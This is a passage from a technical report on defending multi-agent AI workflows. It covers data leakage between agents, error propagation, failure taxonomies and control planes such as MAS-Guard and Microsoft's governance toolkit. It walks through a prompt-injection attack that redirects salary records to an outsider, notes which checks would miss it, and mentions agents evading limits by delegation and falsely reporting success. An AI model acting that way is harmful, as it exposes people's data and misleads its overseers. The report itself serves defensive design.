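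The paper is also inconsistent about which shared fields count as violations. Its formal definition exempts the fields that a task needs, but a list of definitions elsewhere treats all vault data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under the second rule, a worker would commit a violation even if it received only the patient's name that it needed to book an appointment. Under either rule, one field is enough for a violation, so the headline rates count a stray phone number the same as a full medical record.

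The rates also vary with the set-up. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks or defences, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked in messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but 69.3% of the benign runs there also leaked, so attacks cannot explain it. The same kind of agent traffic produced rates that differed by a factor of two, and the cause is unknown.

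The experiments ran from October 2025 to January 2026, but all five models date from 2024. Every multi-agent run in the main experiment had just two agents and an English-language task. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a workflow built on the models of late 2026. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large suggests that a newer model could leak much less. The finding that messages leaked more often than final outputs is more reliable, because it held for every model and in every domain.

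In a further test of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that in 62% to 86% of cases, agents included unneeded sensitive data in the arguments they sent to outside tools. This is closer to actual disclosure because the data leaves the system, as it would in event 7 of the office workflow. The finding supports OpenAI's advice to check the tool call, and suggests checking for personal data there as well as in the final answer.

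### Defences in the same study

El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared defences on a smaller set of benign scenarios chosen to provoke disclosure. Without any defence, 48% of final outputs and 31% of internal channels leaked. A filter that removed sensitive data from outputs cut output leaks to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Llama Guard reduced output leaks to 6% and PromptGuard to 8%, but internal leaks stayed at 30% and 29%. Both classifiers worked at the system's boundary and did not receive the messages between agents, so we can infer little from these results about how well they would judge such messages. Instructions to respect privacy, which do reach the agents, reduced output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%.

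An interceptor that masks disallowed fields in messages and memory before another agent can read them reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, and most of the lost tasks required the agents to share data. In another 50 scenarios with a complete ban on sharing sensitive data, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

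Unlike an ordinary guardrail, the interceptor had a list, supplied by the benchmark, of every sensitive field and the few that each task needed. A company would have to write such a list for each kind of task. A general personal-data filter could not replace it, because a diagnosis may be essential in a message about an insurance claim but unnecessary in one about an appointment.

### A guardrail on every agent

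An operator could respond by putting a guardrail on every agent, which current products make fairly easy. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) shows a company how to package its guardrails so that any team can install them and apply them automatically to every model call. Google's *Cisco AI Defense* describes a commercial guardrail that developers can attach to one agent or, as a plugin, to all the agents in an application. If placed correctly, guardrails can check all ten events in the office workflow, and a filter for personal data could catch the salary records as early as event 4.

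More checks also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless events and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless run with n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, two checks would interrupt about 2% of harmless runs and ten would interrupt almost 10%.

More fundamentally, each check still receives only its own event. In event 6, the orchestrator sends the notification agent some salary records and an email address. This is proper if a user in human resources asked to send the records to the company's payroll provider, but it is an attack if the address came from an instruction hidden in the database. The text of event 6 could be identical in both cases, and the difference is in events 1 and 4. A filter that blocks all salary data would stop both the attack and the payroll work.

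The check needs both the conversation history and an input guardrail that runs, but each of OpenAI's two ways of connecting agents provides only one of these. In a handoff, the new agent receives the history, but its input guardrail does not run. When the orchestrator calls a specialist as a tool, the specialist's input guardrail should run, but the specialist receives only the text the orchestrator wrote for it.

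Sometimes a violation appears only when messages are combined. Suppose the database agent reports the average salary in each department and, in a later message, the number of people in each department. If one department has a single employee, the two messages together reveal that person's salary, but separate checks would pass both because each contains only ordinary statistics.

A developer can let guardrails use information from earlier steps. The nested runs in OpenAI's SDK share a context object with the main run, and guardrails can read it. The program could store the user's request and the approved recipient there at event 1, add a note when the database agent reads salary data, and have the notification agent's guardrail check all of this information. A Google plugin could keep the same information for every agent in an application. Either approach would be a small version of the shared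 record Σ in Kaptein and colleagues' policy function, and the developer would have to decide what to record and which rules should use it.

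## Where do errors enter a chain of agents, and how do they spread?

A workflow can go wrong without an attacker. Every step has some chance of error, and later steps build on its result. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error spoils the final result. If the errors are independent, the final result is correct about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

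Suppose also that the operator has a check that catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. How much it helps depends on where in the chain it runs and whether it can repair an error or only stop the run.

| Checks | Right | Wrong | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| One at the end that can only reject | 36% | 13% | 51% |
| One after every step that can only reject | 36% | 8% | 56% |
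| One after every step that also repairs | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Repair after every step, plus rejection at the end | 82% | 4% | 15% |

The end check stops four fifths of the 64% of runs that contain an error. With repair after every step, an error survives only if the agent makes one and the check misses it, which happens in 1% of steps (0.05 × 0.2). The run is then correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

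The end check lets through a wrong result in 13% of runs, compared with 18% for the repairing checks, but it blocks half of all runs. Checks between steps mainly save usable work, and only if they can repair errors. Step checks that only reject leave the share of correct runs at 36%. If an operator instead restarted every blocked run until the end check accepted one, 74% of results would be right and 26% wrong, and each accepted result would take about 41 steps on average. The repairing checks would redo less than one step per run.

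These figures overstate the benefit of the checks because they assume every repair works. A real agent that redoes a step may make the same mistake again. The last row also assumes the end check misses different errors from the step checks. If both kinds of check use the same model and miss the same errors, the end check might catch none of the remaining errors, and 18% of results would still be wrong.

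### When agents reuse an error

The assumption that agents' errors are independent is the least realistic one, because agents read and reuse each other's text. If the database agent in the office workflow reports an outdated headcount, the orchestrator passes it on and the notification agent puts it in the email, though neither makes a new mistake.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this reuse much as epidemiologists model a contagious disease, following a single false claim through a group of agents. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or reaches a conclusion that would fail without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count.

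Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The update rule is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading output that contains it. The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round, for example after checking a source. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that does not hold it yet. The product, taken over every agent j whose output agent i reads, is the probability that none of them passes on the claim in that round.

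In this model, an agent is much more likely to adopt a false claim when several colleagues repeat it. With β = 0.4, the probability is 40% after reading the claim from one colleague and 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, after reading it from four. The model treats the four messages as independent attempts, even if all four colleagues got the claim from the same source.

While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies to a linear one:

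s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t)

Here s is the list of all the agents' probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. Early growth depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. Roughly, it is the factor by which a signal grows per round as it circulates through the links. The claim spreads in the early rounds if:

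β·ρ(A) > δ

In a star of five agents with two-way links, the hub passes the claim to four workers in one round and all four pass it back in the next. This is a factor of four over two rounds, or two per round, so ρ(A) is 2. In a mesh of five, each agent reads the other four in every round, so ρ(A) is 4. If β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, β·ρ(A) is 0.2 in the star, which is less than δ, and the claim fades by about a tenth per round. In the mesh, β·ρ(A) is 0.4, which is more than δ, and the claim grows by about a tenth per round. Agents with the same β and δ can therefore suppress an error in one topology and amplify it in another.

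### Why the condition is silent about a one-way chain

In a strictly one-way chain, nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so the spectral radius is zero. The condition for growth through feedback can therefore never hold, however likely the agents are to adopt a false claim. The error can still travel from the first agent to the last and make the final result wrong. If each agent reads its predecessor once and adopts the claim with probability 92%, the claim reaches the fifth agent with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%.

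In the same paper, Xie and colleagues calibrated the model by connecting five agents as a two-way star, a complete mesh and a one-way chain, and running each for five rounds in 20 trials. By the last round, the planted signal had reached 100% of the agents in the star, 98% in the mesh and 92% in the chain, although an operator who computed only the spectral radius would have rated the chain as safe.

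The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weak evidence for the model, because each fit adjusts two parameters to four points. The signal was also a meaningless random codeword, so the experiment measured how readily agents copy a string, which may differ from how readily they believe a false statement. The fitted correction rates were almost zero (0.025 at most), which puts the star and the mesh far above the threshold, so no test came close enough to show that the threshold is in the right place. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor.

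### Planted errors in six frameworks

In the paper's other experiments, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningful error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested six popular agent frameworks, each running a team of three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several teams included a reviewer to check the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

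The notice was in the first agent's system instructions, and that placement matters a great deal. Developers expect a model to follow its system instructions, so the result partly measures obedience. It fairly represents what happens when a developer forgets to update a configuration file, but it is weaker evidence about an ordinary mistake by one agent in the middle of a task.

When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, the share of infected final outputs was near zero in most settings, although it reached 47% for one framework on mathematical problems. Claims that an attacker had framed to look legitimate reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, yet LangGraph's rates were close to 100%, so topology alone does not determine how far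 an error spreads.

In a star, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that started at the hub infected 100% in both star frameworks. One that started at a worker infected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the other workers saw it only if the hub adopted it first. The hub therefore limits the spread of its workers' errors but not of its own. In the office workflow, the orchestrator's messages (events 2 and 6) are thus more important to check than their harmless appearance suggests.

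Xie and colleagues also measured the effect of late correction. Intervening at step 2 left an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the faulty material that agents produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if a late correction were just as easy to make. It is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation, which is that agents grow more resistant to correction, but it does show how much work an operator would have to find and redo. The paper's own remedy records where each claim came from.

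### An error at one agent and an error that all agents share

These results mix errors in the input that all the agents share with errors in one agent's input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They planted factual errors in questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models and six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh.

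An error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Without errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but an error in the shared input still lowered its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. One smaller model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh workflow, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop.

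A plausible explanation is that an agent with a correct copy of the facts can contradict another agent whose copy is wrong. If every copy contains the same error, no agent has grounds to object. Adding reviewers will not help much in that case unless they can consult another source.

An error at one agent may not have such a small effect in a workflow of specialists. In the office workflow, only the database agent reads the database. If that agent misreports a figure, the orchestrator has nothing to check it against, so the error behaves more like one in a shared input.

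Yu and colleagues also offer a way to estimate spread that works for one-way chains. They treat every call to an agent as a separate point, so that a loop of three rounds becomes a longer path with no way back. They then measure how strongly each agent responds to an error in its input. Multiplying the responses along a path gives that path's contribution to the final error, and adding up all the paths gives the total:

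G = C·(I + W + W² + … + W^L)·M·B

B describes how the planted error enters the agents' inputs, M how each agent responds to its input, W how errors pass from one agent's output to the next's, and C which output counts as final. L is the number of links in the longest path. In a simple chain whose agents pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of an error, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%. The spectral radius of W is zero here too, but the sum is finite and the estimate is not zero.

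These estimates ranked experimental conditions well, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best simpler method. The predicted sizes were much less accurate, off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could use the method to decide which workflow to examine first, but not to predict how often it will fail.

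The method also helps find where an error entered. The agent with the worst output may only have received bad input, so Yu and colleagues subtract the deterioration that its predecessors explain and look at what remains. When they disabled one agent's function, this identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on each agent's own change. In a repair test, they disabled selected agents and then restored the instructions of at most one. Using their method to choose that agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged workflow's 32%.

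### What the 17-fold figure measures

Many discussions of agent teams repeat the much more alarming claim that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold. It comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran 260 configurations across nine models, five arrangements of agents and six sets of tasks, giving teams and single agents equal reasoning budgets.

The results ranged from 81% better than a single agent to 70% worse. The best result came from a star arrangement, which raised the success rate on financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Separate agents could examine news, company filings and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The worst result came from independent agents, which lowered the success rate on planning tasks in the game Minecraft from 57% to 17%. Every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent on those tasks. In one example, a team assigned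 one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the third step needed an agent of its own.

The average difference from a single agent across all the teams was −0.3%. The best-supported pattern was that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models will pass 45% on more kinds of task, so on this evidence teams will improve accuracy on a narrower range of tasks. The study gave teams and single agents equal budgets, which left each team member less room to reason, so a company willing to spend more on a team than on one agent could see better results.

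Kim and colleagues based the 17-fold figure on traces, the logs of everything the agents wrote and did during a run. They used the text in these logs to estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, so the figure does not count wrong answers. At the task level, they found that the team's failure rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Trace-level factor | Task-level ratio |
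|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Star with some direct links | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Star | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the overall success rates. It is slightly lower than the range in the paper, possibly because of a difference in averaging. A 17-fold rise in failures was impossible in this experiment because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. A team that failed on every task would have had a ratio of only 1.9.

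The trace-level factor also did not significantly predict success on its own once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other properties of the teams (p = 0.66). The misreading is still easy to make, because the paper's introduction describes individual mistakes that cascade to the final output. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) lists the 17.2 and 4.4 figures in a summary table as support for a theory of error amplification, without the task-level ratios. A reader of that table could easily conclude that a hub prevents three quarters of wrong answers, but the task-level failure rates are 54% for the star and 63% for independent agents.

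### Failures of design, coordination and verification

None of these experiments shows where errors come from when nobody plants them. The usual reference for that is MAST, a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts helped develop it by reading records of real runs. It sorts failures into 14 modes in three categories. The current version covers 1,642 runs of seven frameworks, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on using agents to investigate faults, lists the share of failures in each category. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

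| Category | Share | Some of the modes | Example in the office workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task specification (11.8%) | The orchestrator asks for "department data" (event 2), and the database agent returns individual records |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) | The database agent's summary omits that the figures are a year old (event 5), and the orchestrator does not ask |
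| Verification | 23.5% | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | The email service reports a failure (event 8), but the orchestrator tells the user that the email has gone out (event 10) |

The categories suggest where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, matches them to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

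Content guardrails would miss most failures of this sort. In the examples above, a filter for personal data might catch the individual records, but the year-old figures and the false confirmation would pass because the text is harmless. A simple rule in ordinary code could require every summary to state the date of its data, or forbid a confirmation unless the email service has reported success. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* goes further and moves progress tracking, the decision to stop and verification out of the language model and into ordinary code. The paper justifies this partly by noting that design and verification together account for over two thirds of the failures in MAST. That figure shows how common these failures are, but the change wouldn't prevent all of them. Some design failures, such as an ambiguous task, would remain.

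The shares are rough because a language model labelled the full set of runs and the systems used models that are now well out of date. Newer models may follow instructions better, but they cannot perform a check that the developer left out of the workflow. Cemri and colleagues found that changing one system's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%, though many failures remained.

MAST also fits some workflows better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, require a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context, as agents from different companies would. Those teams have other problems that MAST has no category for. For example, they may fail to discover an available agent with the right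 capability.

How agents are connected affects which failures are likely. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares arrangements of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, agents that criticised each other's estimates abandoned a correct minority view, which is a coordination failure. In another, a one-way chain turned thin evidence into a confident estimate because no later agent checked what it had received, which is a verification failure. These are individual cases, but they are consistent with how the agents were connected, since later agents in a chain cannot send questions back and a mesh exposes every agent to the majority's opinion.

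### When agents correct one another

Agents can also remove errors, which is one of the main arguments for using several. Kim and colleagues found that arrangements in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial analysis. Independent agents, whose outputs were not compared, made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

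The star was especially good at catching omissions, where an agent leaves out something that it or another agent has already established. The omission rate was 8.3% in the star, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent. The contradiction rate was also lower, at 9.1% compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. According to Banu, this is to be expected because a hub has to collect every worker's output to combine them, so it can compare them with little extra work. The comparison works only where the outputs overlap, however, and the hub in the office workflow receives the statistics from one agent and a delivery report from another.

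Coordination also introduces errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. Kim and colleagues recorded rates of 1.8% in the star, 3.2% in the mesh and 12.4% in the star with extra direct links. These errors, and the reasoning budget that messages use, may be why fewer factual errors did not lead to many more completed tasks.

In principle, other agents could correct many of the errors in the 20-step example. Suppose three agents perform every step and the majority's answer goes forward. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.7% of steps, and 86% of runs finish correctly. That is better than the repairing checks, but it takes three times as much computation as the original run. If all three agents make half of their errors together, perhaps because they use the same model or read the same faulty document, the share of correct runs drops to 58%.

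An operator might try to make errors more independent by mixing models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, with little success. The mixed stars scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than stars using only the stronger model. The mixed meshes scored 2 points higher, but most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger model in the mix. The harm from weaker members usually outweighed any benefit from having different blind spots.

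*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate between agents does not consistently outperform voting or combining separate answers. An agent can give up a correct answer to agree with another agent, or keep relying on an unsupported claim through later rounds. In the contagion model's terms, discussion raises both the correction rate and the transmission rate, and which effect is larger depends on whether the agents bring evidence or only opinions.

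This helps to reconcile the experiments' results. An error at one agent did little damage when the others had the correct facts, and a worker's error usually stopped at the hub. Errors did the most damage when they entered through shared input or through the instructions of an agent that the rest depended on. An operator who can check only part of the workflow should probably start with that input and those instructions, and give the checker a source that the agents did not supply.

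Even a correct objection has no effect unless the workflow acts on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* calls this failure mode "detection without consequence". For example, the notification agent might notice that a headcount looks implausible and mention it in its delivery report (event 9), but by then the email has gone out. To prevent that, the workflow would need a rule that holds the send call while an objection is open.

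## How does a control plane decide what each agent may do?

To hold an email while an agent's objection is unresolved, a workflow needs a component that receives both the objection and the send call. A control plane can do this if the software connecting the agents passes it every event before the event takes effect. MAS-Guard, the Oracle system that the office workflow comes from, is a good example because Kachuee and colleagues publish the full format of its rules. In their tests, MAS-Guard cut the attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model the agents used.

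Each decision is a function:

G(eₜ, e₁ … eₜ₋₁, C, Π) → (yₜ, mₜ)

Here eₜ is the current event, e₁ … eₜ₋₁ are the earlier ones, C is the set of charters (the contracts for the agents' roles), and Π is the policy for the whole application. The output yₜ is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the event violates the policy, and mₜ is the action to take. The same text can therefore pass or fail depending on which agent sends it and when in the task it is sent.

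### A charter for the notification agent

A charter describes a role in terms that software can check. Its author picks from fixed lists of nine message formats, eleven kinds of risky content and seven capabilities. The author also describes permitted or prohibited topics in ordinary sentences. This charter adapts an example in the paper to the office workflow.

| Part of the charter | Entry for the notification agent | Checked by |
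|---|---|---|
| Objective | Email the result of a user's request to the person the user named | Background for the model's judgements |
| Accepted formats | Plain text, JSON | Code |
| Prohibited content | Credentials, shell commands | Code or a classifier |
| Prohibited topics | A recipient the user did not name; data the request does not need | A language model |
| Permitted capabilities | Internet access | Code |
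| Prohibited capabilities | Running code, operating a computer, persistent memory | Code |

A full charter lists formats, content and topics twice, once for messages the agent receives and once for those it sends. Personal data is deliberately not on the list of prohibited content, because a ban would block legitimate payroll emails, in which even the recipient's address is personal data.

The control plane assigns a charter to each running agent, and agents with the same role can share one. In a benchmark where attacks altered some agents' descriptions, Kachuee and colleagues kept those agents bound to the charters of their original roles. An attack that makes the notification agent act as an auditor does not change what the agent's owner permits it to do.

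### Checks in ordinary code

MAS-Guard uses deterministic checks wherever code can make the decision. It finds the charters of the sender and receiver, then looks up the route between the two agents in the lists of banned and permitted routes. A ban overrides a permission, and the developer chooses what happens on routes that are on neither list.

The office workflow has six participants: the user, three agents, the database and the email service. There are 30 possible one-way routes between them, and the ten events use ten of these. If the developer blocks the other 20, the database agent cannot contact the email service directly, even if the message looks harmless. An attacker who hijacked the database agent would have to go through the orchestrator, where further checks apply.

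A message sent along a permitted route must still pass those checks. Its declared format must fit both the sender's charter and the receiver's. The capability check relies on signals from the agent's runtime, so an agent that only writes about running code does not trigger it. Simple rules can also catch some suspicious content. In one test, an attacker steered a programming agent towards a remote reporting service, and MAS-Guard blocked the agent's message because it contained a web address, which the charter prohibited.

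These controls do not stop an attack that uses only permitted routes, formats and capabilities. The orchestrator sends salary records and an outsider's address as plain text over a permitted route to the notification agent, which has internet access because its ordinary work requires it.

### Checks that need judgement

For such cases, MAS-Guard uses a semantic check, in which a language model compares the message with the topics in the charters. In an education test set, an attacker claimed to be an e-learning director and expanded a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The format and capability checks passed the request, but the semantic check blocked it. The semantic check also makes mistakes, and once blocked a harmless document request as excessive although it contained only fields that the task allowed.

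Where an agent's runtime permits it, MAS-Guard adds three local checks, also made by a language model, for injections in user messages, injections in tool results, and tool calls the user did not intend. The next table follows the salary attack, which starts with an instruction hidden in the query result. Each row applies only if all earlier checks missed the attack.

| Event | Main semantic check | Effect on the attack |
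|---|---|---|
| 1. User request | Injection in the user's message | None yet |
| 2. Task for the database agent | Both agents' charters | None yet |
| 3. Query | Database agent's charter (the local check skips read-only tools) | None yet |
| 4. Query result | Injection in a tool result | Can block the hidden instruction before the agent reads it |
| 5. Summary of the data | Both agents' charters | Can block individual records if a charter limits the reply to statistics |
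| 6. Message to the notification agent | Both agents' charters | Can block the outsider's address and the unneeded records |
| 7. Send call | Unintended tool call; notification agent's charter | The local check passes it; the charter check can block it |
| 8. Send result | Injection in a tool result | Too late |
| 9. Delivery report | Both agents' charters | Too late |
| 10. Final answer | Orchestrator's charter | Too late |

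Event 7 passes the local check because the user asked for an email. Kachuee and colleagues designed that check to judge whether the user wanted this kind of action and left checking the address to other rules. The charter check covers the send call only if the operator registers the email service as a participant, as Kachuee and colleagues did in their test version of this workflow. The model making the judgement also needs the user's original request to determine whom the user named.

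Code should compare the two addresses, but the charter format has no field for an approved recipient, so the rule becomes a topic that a model has to interpret. A developer would do better to keep the address check in the email function as well.

### Four verdicts, and why the strictest wins

Each check reports only whether it found a violation. The developer decides in advance which of four actions follows:

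- *Allow* lets the event through.
- *Reflect* lets it through but gives the agent feedback, so that it can correct its course.
- *Confirm* pauses the event until the user approves it.
- *Block* stops it.

Reflect suits a badly worded task for the database agent. It would be useless for the send call, because the feedback would arrive after the email had been sent. By default, suspected injections are blocked and unintended tool calls require confirmation.

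When checks disagree, the control plane applies the strictest verdict. A majority vote would work badly because the checks cover different things. For event 6 in the salary attack, the route, format and capability checks would all allow the message, outnumbering the only check that considers the recipient. Another model could settle disagreements, but it would introduce its own errors. Under the strict rule, however, one false alarm is enough to interrupt legitimate work.

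Blocking one event also does not necessarily end the workflow. In a test, a different guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, wrongly blocked an internal message carrying the database result. The notification agent then emailed the recipient that the data were unavailable. An operator who wants nothing sent after a block has to write a separate rule.

The timeout and enforcement settings matter as much as the verdicts. Kachuee and colleagues gave MAS-Guard 45 seconds to process each event. If time runs out, it cancels the unfinished checks and lets the event through. A shadow mode records every decision without enforcing it. An operator could use this mode to count false alarms before turning enforcement on, but it provides no protection.

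### Microsoft's toolkit

The Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of packages that a company can install separately, and it changes quickly. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, listed version 3.3.0 as a public preview on 30 April 2026. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes the policy layer of version 5.0, which is also a public preview, and warns that details may change. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, advises companies to lock their installation to an exact version.

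In the 5.0 design, the program running an agent queries the policy engine at eight points: when the agent starts and shuts down, on input and output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. None of these points is specifically for messages between agents, so a developer would have to check those messages before the receiving agent's model call, as with Google's plugins.

Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A short rule checks the arguments of each send call and denies those with external addresses. The rule would always stop the salary email to an outsider, but it would also stop a legitimate report to the payroll provider. MAS-Guard's charter instead sets the permitted recipient according to the user's request, which is more flexible but depends on a model's judgement.

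The two systems offer similar verdicts.

| What happens | MAS-Guard | Microsoft's policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| The event proceeds | Allow | Allow |
| It proceeds with a comment | Reflect (feedback to the agent) | Warn (a recorded or displayed warning) |
| It proceeds in altered form | – | Transform |
| It waits for a person | Confirm | Escalate |
| It stops | Block | Deny |

Transform would be useful in event 5, where the engine could remove names and keep the statistics. Microsoft's engine also denies an action if an error occurs during the check, while MAS-Guard allows it after a timeout. Microsoft's choice is safer for a send call, but in a busy workflow an operator might reasonably let a read-only query proceed without a completed check.

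### Identity, privilege and delegation

Rules about what each agent may do work only if agents cannot impersonate one another. According to Microsoft, the toolkit verifies a cryptographic signature on messages between agents. The sender signs with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a matching public key. This proves which agent sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The content can still be unsafe, because a hijacked orchestrator would put a valid signature on a message containing the attacker's address.

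Signatures alone achieve little, as one experiment illustrates. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) placed ten agents running on a Grok model in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal or attack each other. Without controls, the agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. With every action signed and recorded but no rule enforced, the average was 8.7. That difference means little, because there were only three runs of each kind and the number of crimes in a run ranged from 0 to 33. A rule that refused the four crime tools necessarily reduced crimes to zero.

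The toolkit also keeps a trust score for each agent and has four privilege levels, which Microsoft calls execution rings. When agents control machinery, Microsoft suggests putting those calls in a separate ring with human approval. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* lists the rings, trust scores that decline and an automatic kill switch as the defences against rogue agents.

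A falling score helps only if the agent loses permissions as a result. In another of their studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues imposed 57 sanctions on agents for proven crimes. After 49 of them, the same agent committed another crime, with a median gap of one hour of game time. Nearly all the sanctions fell on a single agent that had been instructed to create conflict, so this may not hold for agents in general. But an operator should not expect a penalty to reform an agent whose instructions still encourage the penalized behavior.

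An agent that lacks a permission may try to get around the limit by delegating the task to a more powerful agent. Microsoft's *Changelog* lists "Parent Deny Immutable" and "Trust Ceiling Propagation" among its design decisions. Judging by their titles, a lower-level policy cannot lift a ban set above it, and an agent cannot pass on more trust than it has. Under such limits, an orchestrator barred from reading salary records could not obtain them by delegating the query.

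Applying the limit strictly in a star topology would require the orchestrator to hold every permission its workers use, making it the most valuable agent to hijack. One way to avoid this is to cap each agent's permissions at those of the user who made the request. The database agent could then read only what that user may read, and the orchestrator would need no database access.

### Circuit breakers

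A circuit breaker stops an agent or a connection after repeated problems, even if each problem would be tolerable alone. Microsoft suggests using one to halt agents when the quality of incoming data declines. The toolkit can also cap the number of tool calls.

MAS-Guard has an optional rule of this kind with four settings: a window of events, the share that must violate the policy, a minimum number of events, and a cooling-off period. For example, a developer could isolate an agent for ten minutes if at least half of its last eight messages broke a rule. The rule could contain an agent stuck in a loop of bad requests, but it would not stop the salary attack, which needs only one email.

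### From proposals to actions

A control plane can also prevent a model from issuing commands at all. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a design for cloud computing in which the model instead submits a structured proposal with a justification. Code checks the proposal against the policy and the actual state of the system, and a second check compares it with the justification and with what the model knew. If an agent proposed shutting down a server that it believed was idle but that held a critical database, the control plane would refuse.

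The model also works with disguised identifiers, which the control plane converts into real ones only after approving the action. In the office workflow, the notification agent would propose an email to "recipient 1", and the control plane would fill in the address the user gave in event 1. An attacker's address would have no identifier, so the agent could not propose emailing it. This protection fails if an agent has another way to send email, so He and Yu assume that every change to the system goes through the control plane.

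### Rules on the order of agents

Route rules specify which agents may contact each other, but not when or how often. In the office workflow, the route table lets the orchestrator contact the notification agent before the database agent has answered, or five times in a row. A control-flow rule fixes the permitted order in advance. Kachuee and colleagues cite ControlValve, a defence that makes a group of agents follow such an order.

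For the office task, the order would be user, orchestrator, database agent, orchestrator, notification agent, orchestrator, user, with at most one email. The control plane would track the current position in this order and refuse any step that the order does not allow next. If the hidden instruction caused the orchestrator to request a second email containing the salary records, the control plane would refuse the request without having to judge the email's content. The rule would not stop an attacker from changing the address in the one permitted email, because the order would be the same.

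The order must come from a source the attacker cannot alter. A developer can write it for a routine task, or a program can derive it from the user's request before any agent reads outside data. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe CaMeL, a single-agent system that derives both the steps and the data flow from the trusted request. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

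That is a modest loss, but some work fits the method poorly. A research agent often chooses its next step based on what it has just read, and a rule loose enough to permit this also lets an attacker do more. Even a routine workflow needs branches for retries and failures. If the developer forgets the branch for a failed database query, the control plane will block a reasonable retry.

### Human approval deep in a workflow

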